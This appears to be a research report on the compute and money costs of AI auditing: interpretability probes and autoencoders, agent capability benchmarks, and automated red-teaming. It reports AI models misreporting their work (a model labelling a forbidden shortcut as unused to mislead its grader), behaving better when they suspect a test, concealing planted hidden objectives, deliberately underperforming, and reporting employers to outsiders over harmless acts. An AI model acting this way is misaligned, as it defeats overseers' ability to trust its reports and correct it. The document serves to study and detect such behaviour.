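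The labels are probably the larger expense, though a language model can supply them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and label the examples for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe was meant to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. It improved significantly when they added as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

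A probe adds almost no compute if the model is already running. On Gemma 2 9B, it takes about 7,000 FLOP per token, compared with 18 billion for the model itself. Probes are somewhat less accurate than language model monitors. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model monitor caught 55%. The probes used about a millionth as much compute as such monitors.

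Probes can also fail on text unlike their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The paper's best probe for detecting hacking requests made fewer errors than a language model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain reduced errors further. Google uses such probes to monitor customers, which is outside the audit share, but an auditor could also run them on test transcripts.

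### Steering vectors and comparisons between versions

A steering vector changes what a model does. The auditor runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Adding this difference, v, to the activations while the model writes pushes it toward the first group:

h′ = h + αv

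The number α sets the strength of the steering, and nothing needs training. Processing a thousand pairs of 200-token prompts would take about half as much compute as the probe above, and each steered answer takes about as much as an ordinary one.

Anthropic used steering in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 because models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than they otherwise would. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors made from a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. The auditors subtracted these vectors during nine alignment tests. The model had shown clear signs of recognising three of the tests, and stronger steering steadily reduced those signs.

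Developers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes its behaviour. They run both versions on the same text, which takes two ordinary passes, and subtract one set of activations from the other. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with six small models they had fine-tuned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. The differences could reveal the subject of the bad advice even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

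This comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside evaluator of a closed model seldom has. In a frontier model, the difference would also include every other change from fine-tuning, so a single bad behavior would probably be harder to spot.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues insert the activations early in the copy's computation, followed by a question in plain English. They trained the copy on about a million examples (65 million tokens) with known answers, such as whether a text was positive or which words came next. Training changed only a small add-on to the copy. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B, or about $20 and $180 at $2 per GPU-hour.

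Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at peak speed, 90 H200-hours provide 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.005% of the training compute.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model. The first, V, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the error

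‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the text is nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward V for descriptions from which R can rebuild the activation. For Gemma 3 27B, this second stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips (576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150) and raised the explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. This stage used at most 0.09% as much compute as training the model, and probably nearer 0.01%, since reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

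| Method | Model studied | Compute to build it | Share of the model's training compute | Compute to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.000003% | about 7,000 FLOP per token |
| Steering vector, 1,000 pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.000002% | one more answer per prompt |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours | at most 0.005% | one short answer per question |
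| NLA, second stage only | Gemma 3 27B | 576 H100-hours | at most 0.09% | about 500 tokens per activation |
| One dictionary, 131,072 features | Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.01% | about 1 billion FLOP per token |

NLAs are expensive to use. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. At $25 per million, Anthropic's price for output from its Opus models, that would cost $125. Describing 50 tokens chosen at random would cost 63 cents but could easily miss the important passage.

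The descriptions are also unreliable. NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. Activation oracles also make false claims, and the question itself may suggest a false answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which makes it hard to tell whether the oracle adds anything. The paper partly addresses these problems with better training conversations and activations from several layers.

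### Dictionaries against probes

Smith and colleagues trained their probe to test whether dictionaries help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few dictionary features to work better on the new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

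The linear probe did better instead, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector based on a single feature could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, and training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the dictionary's copy of the activations also lost 0.04 to 0.05 points on the new prompts, so the copy was missing some of the relevant information.

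Partly because of these results, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. It kept them as one tool among several, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later. The SAEs had been useful for checking the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

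A bigger dictionary may not help with this kind of task. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compares dictionaries of different sizes trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary that took the most compute used 128 times as much as the one that took the least, with 16 times as many features and eight times as many training tokens. On 113 classification tasks, all of them scored between 0.77 and 0.79, a difference too small for the benchmark to measure, while a probe on the original activations scored 0.93. The comparison with the probe is a little unfair to the dictionaries, because their detectors could use at most five features.

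### Models with planted flaws

Probes are best suited to detecting a known kind of harm. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has a harder job, which Marks and colleagues set out to test in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

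Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about any of this, and three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Those three had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The game therefore doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, as distinct from access to the data.

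Later experiments with AI agents in place of the teams suggest that the data mattered more, at least for dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on a corpus without them. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for the documents. In their own experiment, they trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text. Agents with the NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, while the SAE did not help.

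The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had already learned from the documents. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but not the objective behind them. Agents that could search the pretraining text, which included the documents, did well without any tools for looking inside the model.

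A single flawed model is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56. The researchers made them from Llama 3.3 70B, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, writing 25,000 tokens, which would cost 63 cents even at Opus prices. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

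The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this rate to 58.0% by having another model write many fragments of raw text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Having the target write the user's side of a conversation raised the rate to 53.2%, and forcing the first words of the target's answers raised it to 51.6%, again with another model supplying the inputs. None of these three tools improved on conversation when the agent had to write its own inputs.

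Internal tools helped only with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, and SAEs added little for any type of model. Steering toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

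The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing. Average success on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit that uses little compute and finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tests with planted flaws probably make tools that look inside a model seem better than they are. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual traces in the activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that have no reason to be there. But when a flaw arises naturally, the cause is often something ordinary in the prompt.

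For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses to mostly real user prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After an agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Each investigation ran 10 to 15 such experiments and cost about $2, excluding the compute for running the model under study.

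They then tested whether internal tools could help predict the results of these experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed change, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve its predictions. The largest improvement at any setting for Gemma 3 27B was 0.004 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, well within the margin of error. Having Claude Fable 5 refine the prompts and settings overnight made no difference. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of cases where the change had an effect.

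This is good evidence that an auditor should run an experiment when one is possible. It is weaker evidence about questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model privately suspected a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites Karvonen and colleagues for the view that current internal tools do not clearly help AI auditors.

### What internal methods added before releases

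One of Anthropic's main uses of internal methods has been to check whether a model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised the test, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned it. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of transcripts showed such signs. The measure is crude, because a transcript counted if any one of 50 sampled tokens produced a description suggesting that the model recognised a test. It also missed cases in a blackmail test where the model had written that it suspected a test.

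The NLA also helped explain specific faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a label stating that it had not. The descriptions indicated that the model was trying to mislead whatever system would grade its work.

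These findings helped Anthropic trace faults and judge how far it could trust its tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe a finding that decided whether a model was released. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Karvonen and colleagues note that most interpretability examples in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 come with caveats about how far to trust them.

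### Whether a large interpretability budget pays

For flaws that an auditor can name, the evidence favours the methods that use less compute. Probes detect harmful requests better than dictionaries do, and when an auditor can change the prompt, a $2 experiment gives a better answer than any of the internal tools. A developer who used 15% of training compute on dictionaries for these purposes would waste most of it.

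The argument for dictionaries is that a probe finds only what somebody thought to label. AuditBench offers some support for this. In one group of its models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, conversation found the bias in 1 of 16 runs, and adding an SAE raised that to 8. But an activation oracle reached 14, and two of the prompting tools reached 15. Dictionaries may also miss much of what nobody has labeled. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

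NLAs have a better record on unknown flaws and take much less compute than a full suite of dictionaries. But similar hints may be easy to get without them. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained, including the answers in Russian, and asked two older Claude models for possible causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. That doesn't show that Anthropic's auditors would have checked the right guess first, but generating a list of guesses takes almost no compute.

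Dictionaries may still be worth the compute for finding flaws that neither conversation nor a description in words can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put into words the secret phrase that triggers a planted behaviour, even though other internal methods can detect it. But a dictionary would need to be very large, or trained on the right data, to have a feature for such a rare phrase.

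## The cost of capability evaluations

None of the internal tools above can measure how much a model can do, so an evaluator has to let the model attempt real tasks. One attempt can cost from a few cents to several hundred dollars, depending mostly on the model's price and how long the evaluator lets it work.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Most tests of dangerous skills now use agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the actions the model outputs and returns the results to it. The scaffold provides tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and determines how much of the earlier work remains in the model's input.

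*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to measure whether agents can do AI research. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent has to write code from scratch that reproduces the results of a machine learning paper from a 2024 conference. It may browse the web but not look at the original code. When the agent stops, the evaluators run its code on a clean machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

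Starace and colleagues then grade each attempt against pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. A human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the team used a language model, o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt and scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human graders. Grading costs almost nothing when an ordinary program can do it. In a capture-the-flag hacking task, for example, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and a program checks its answer.

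The evaluator also sets a token budget and decides how many times to repeat each task, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The total is

cost = tasks × attempts × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading per attempt)

Some tasks also need chips of their own, for instance because the agent has to train a small model.

### Published budgets

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, or about 115,000 tokens and less than $2 per run. It ran each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) calculates that running each combination eight times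 would have cost about $320,000.

Costs vary widely around the average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the costs of 242 benchmark runs from the same leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, a single task cost from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

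Tests of AI research skills are expensive in a different way, because the agent trains models as part of the task. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent gets one A10, a fairly small Nvidia GPU, for 24 hours per competition, so one attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours. RE-Bench, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, has seven research tasks that each run for up to eight hours on one to six H100 GPUs. The table gives the cost of testing one agent once on each full benchmark, mostly from Hugging Face's figures.

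| Benchmark | Model and year | Chips for the tasks | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 research questions) | various, to April 2026 | none | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | any | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840 for the chips alone |
| MLE-bench | o1-preview, 2024 | 1,800 A10-hours | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | o1, 2025 | one A10 per attempt | about $9,500 |
| PaperBench | GPT-5.5, 2026 | up to 480 H20-hours | about $1,500 without the chips |

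The last row comes from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026). An agent based on GPT-5.5 cost $33 per paper, compared with about $400 for o1 a year earlier. Grading all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, more than the agent's work on them. Even including the chips at $2 an hour, the evaluation would have cost about $2,450, roughly a quarter of the 2025 figure. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 29%, compared with 21% for the best agent in the original test, though the two tests used different graders.

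These sums are tiny for a frontier developer but can seriously constrain anyone else. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which tested an agent that revises scientific papers, spent about $65 and nine GPU-hours per paper and stopped at 30 papers mainly because of its budget. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that volunteers who add tests to a public collection often check them on only 10 to 20% of the data, or on as much of it as $100 will cover.

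For small scientific models, evaluation can cost more than training. The Well contains 16 datasets of simulated physical and biological systems. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on an H100, but evaluating a new model design means training it on every dataset at five settings. This requires 80 training runs and 960 H100-hours, or about $2,400. These runs test a design, so their cost is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a finished language model.

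A closer parallel is Pythia, a set of 16 small language models, each saved at 154 points during training to let researchers study how abilities develop. Hugging Face cites a calculation that testing all 2,464 versions could cost more than training them. If a frontier developer fully audited every saved version of a model, it would also multiply its auditing costs, though its training costs would be far larger than Pythia's.

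### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

Researchers found ways to use much less compute on older benchmarks, in which a model answers thousands of short questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) proposed a method for HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford. Every model first answers a small sample of questions, and only models near the top of the ranking answer more, because the exact rank of a poor model matters little. This used up to 200 times less compute and left the rankings almost unchanged. Most of the questions were redundant because many of them distinguished between the same models.

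Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut, usually only dozens or hundreds in total, and the remaining tasks each take just as long to run. The results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that works well for one scaffold may give misleading results for another.

Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the result provides information about its ability in proportion to

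p × (1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.5, and zero when every agent succeeds or every agent fails. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5.

An auditor could use little even of that saving. The shortened benchmarks ranked the agents well, with rank correlations of about 0.9, but were much worse at predicting their scores. Ndzomga calls the method inappropriate when "absolute capability claims are needed". A safety evaluation has to make such a claim, because it tests whether a model can carry out an attack, and how the model compares with others hardly matters. The rule also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and an auditor needs to know whether a new model can solve them.

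### How many repeats to buy

Repeating tasks multiplies the whole bill, so it is worth knowing what it achieves. Abbas and colleagues compare two sources of random error. One is the choice of tasks, since another set might have been easier or harder. The other is the model's own inconsistency on a given task. With N tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W ÷ K) ÷ N

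B is the variance between tasks, W is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts per task. More attempts reduce only W ÷ K, so Abbas and colleagues recommend repeating each task until W ÷ K is much smaller than B.

Suppose an evaluation has 78 tasks, the variance between tasks (B) is 0.15, and the variance between attempts at the same task (W) is 0.10. With one attempt at each task, the standard error of the average score is 5.7 percentage points. Making ten attempts at each task costs ten times as much and reduces the standard error only to 4.5 points. Attempting 780 different tasks once each would cost the same to run and reduce it to 1.8 points, but someone would have to write the additional tasks.

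Repeated runs are more useful for measuring reliability. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed in all eight runs. A business would care about the lower figure. Someone worried about hacking should care more about whether the agent ever succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. Running each task only once could easily miss tasks the agent can sometimes complete.

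The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has released a tool that stops repeating attempts during an evaluation once the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or no longer changing (AISI, *Optimal stopping*, 2026). In tests on mathematics, science and writing benchmarks, it saved 57 to 97% of the planned attempts without noticeably changing the scores. It would save less in evaluations with only a few planned attempts, as agent evaluations often have. It also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to detect a single rare success.

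### How the token budget changes the result

An evaluator can also save money by stopping each attempt early, but recent evidence suggests that this hides abilities. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, more than any model's context window can hold, so the scaffold replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary.

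Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped there would have recorded these as failures. Late successes are also a problem for methods such as *EarlyEval* (2026), which saves money by predicting the outcome of an agent's run before it ends. A prediction based on earlier models could wrongly classify a run as a failure when a newer model would eventually complete it.

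AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) converts these results into time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier used the lower budget to measure the speed of progress. According to The Decoder, the tested models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the larger budget cut the horizon's estimated doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50 days. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed low budget understates the speed of progress as well as ability.

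Longer tasks take more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks of its own and 211 software tasks from METR, and found that

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^a

where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens. There is a lot of scatter around this line, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software. As a rough guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

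Those round numbers grow faster with task length than the formula predicts. By the formula, a 40-hour task should take 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, or 66 to 200 million if the one-hour task takes 5 million. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, fits the lower figures better. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. A budget for week-long tasks based on the formula alone could therefore be too low by a factor of ten.

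Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons for the rising cost of running agents. Agents may be doing larger jobs, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same job. If token use grows as a power of the time a person would need, an exponent of 1 or less points to larger jobs, because tokens per hour of human work then stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

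However, agents must fail some long tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens. If tokens were the only limit, the formula implies that a budget 20 times as large would make the time horizon at least 20 times as long, but AISI found that it became about seven times as long.

### When more spending buys nothing

On many tests, more expensive runs score no better than cheaper ones, and sometimes worse. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did no better in 21. On a web-browsing benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one using GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* reports results for three scaffolds running the same model, GLM-5, on PaperBench. The most expensive cost $55 per paper and scored 22%,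 the cheapest cost $5 and scored 23%, and the best cost $12 and scored 34%.

The pattern continues with newer models. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (November 2026), which tests analog circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million. A weak agent can use many tokens simply because it is stuck.

Most of these comparisons are between different models or scaffolds, so they don't contradict AISI's result, which came from giving the same agent more tokens. The reasoning comparison kept the model the same, but the higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far below the budgets at which AISI saw late successes. The comparisons do undermine the use of spending as a measure of thoroughness, since a developer could multiply its audit share by ten with a wasteful scaffold and learn nothing more about its model.

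*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it varies the budget while keeping the scaffold fixed. It tests six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
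| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains for mathematics and expert knowledge varied greatly between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

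HealthBench is the clearest case of wasted tokens, since all six models levelled off within 16,000. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice has no such check. But the result depends on how the evaluator uses the tokens, so a test with few tokens may not be enough for medical advice. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted the best answer, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. A user with no reliable way to pick the best of ten answers would gain less.

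### Minimum informative budgets

If a model's success rate is still rising when the evaluator ends the test, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that reports "the model failed" after 2 million tokens has not shown that the model would fail after 50 million. AISI gives an example in which a model's success rate rises from 5% to 30% between those budgets, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a safety policy.

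AISI is therefore trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets. An evaluator would raise the budget until the model stopped solving harder tasks, and would treat a score as informative only from that point. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar test for whether a curve has levelled off:

g = (success rate at the full budget − success rate at half of it) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Here g estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in budget would add. Performance counts as level when g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 percentage points. All ten models examined on AISI's hacking tasks still had a g above 1 at 50 million tokens. The institute's usual tests had therefore not reached a minimum informative budget even with 20 times the tokens it once allowed.

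The test is demanding because 0.3 percentage points is only about two successes in 780 attempts. A couple of lucky runs could make a level curve look as if it were rising, and a few failures could hide a real rise. The test also has to be repeated for every new model, since newer models keep improving at budgets where older ones have stopped. The result applies only to the scaffold used, and a better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

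Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what an attack would cost an efficient criminal. The budget that achieves it is less suitable as a stopping point for an audit, because the hardest tasks may need a much larger budget, which a government or rich criminal group could afford.

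### The price of a large hacking test

Suppose that an evaluator gives a model 78 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the test takes

78 × 10 × 50 million = 39 billion tokens

This would cost $975,000 if every token were charged at the Opus output price of $25 per million. The actual cost would be lower because only a small part of an agent's tokens are output. At each step, the agent receives the transcript again, along with the latest results, and providers charge much less for input than for output, especially for text stored from the previous step. In MLE-bench, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens.

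AISI's actual costs are a better guide. With the same cap, its attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60, partly because many ended early.

| Price used | Cost of 780 attempts |
|---|---|
| AISI's average of $10 per attempt | $7,800 |
| AISI's maximum of $60 for every attempt | $46,800 |
| $25 per million for all 39 billion tokens | $975,000 |

The first figure is the most realistic for models like those AISI tested in early 2026, and evaluating a more expensive model could cost several times as much. Even the last figure is only 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run. By the formula given earlier, processing 39 billion tokens takes about 0.04% of the compute used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens. The true share would be smaller because stored text needs hardly any new computation.

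The cost rises quickly for longer tasks. AISI reported in August 2026 that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At the maximum of $60 for 50 million tokens, or $1.20 per million, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and 780 attempts would cost $936,000. That is still about 0.2% of the cost of the same training run, but it pays for only one set of tasks in one kind of danger, and the token budget may still be too small to show the limits of the model's abilities.

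## The cost of red-teaming, and how many tests are enough

One automated red-teaming test costs roughly $1 to $35, so a developer can run thousands for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But thousands of tests can only show that a failure is uncommon, and a popular model has so many users that uncommon failures happen every day.

### How an automated audit works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI models to investigate a target model. An auditor model simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with, and a judge model scores the transcript.

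A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a plain-English description of what to test. For example, the target might work for a fictional company and find evidence of wrongdoing in its files. The auditor plans the scenario, then writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), sends messages as a user and invents tools such as an email account. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The judge then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and other traits, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

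Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In the wrongdoing scenario, some models reported their employer to outsiders even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Researchers are unlikely to write a fixed test for that in advance, but with Petri they can try such an idea in minutes.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports what Petri audits cost on four recent models. A basic audit of up to 30 turns cost between $0.83 and $1.53, not counting the judge. The current version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seed instructions, so running all of them once at those prices would cost less than $300.

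### Paying for realism

Realism matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced such suspicions in 17 to 21% of audits. Researchers look for unvoiced suspicion by showing the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the target picks the audit, and it would be 50% if the target could not tell them apart. This comparison probably overstates a model's awareness of being tested, since the question prompts the model to look for differences, whereas counting only voiced suspicions probably understates it.

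Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by using more compute on each turn. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action. Each draft then goes through two rounds in which a copy of the target criticises it and the auditor rewrites it. The copy compares the resulting versions in pairs until one is left, which the auditor uses. Each turn takes 32 model calls instead of two.

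| Target | Basic audit | Refined audit | Increase in cost | Realism win rate, basic | Realism win rate, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 21 times | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 23 times | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 18 times | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 29 times | 14% | 23% |

These prices assume that the software reuses stored text efficiently. The researchers' code did not, so they spent as much as $79 per refined audit. The published results on refinement cost about $160,000, including about $59,000 for comparing audits with real transcripts to check whether they were realistic.

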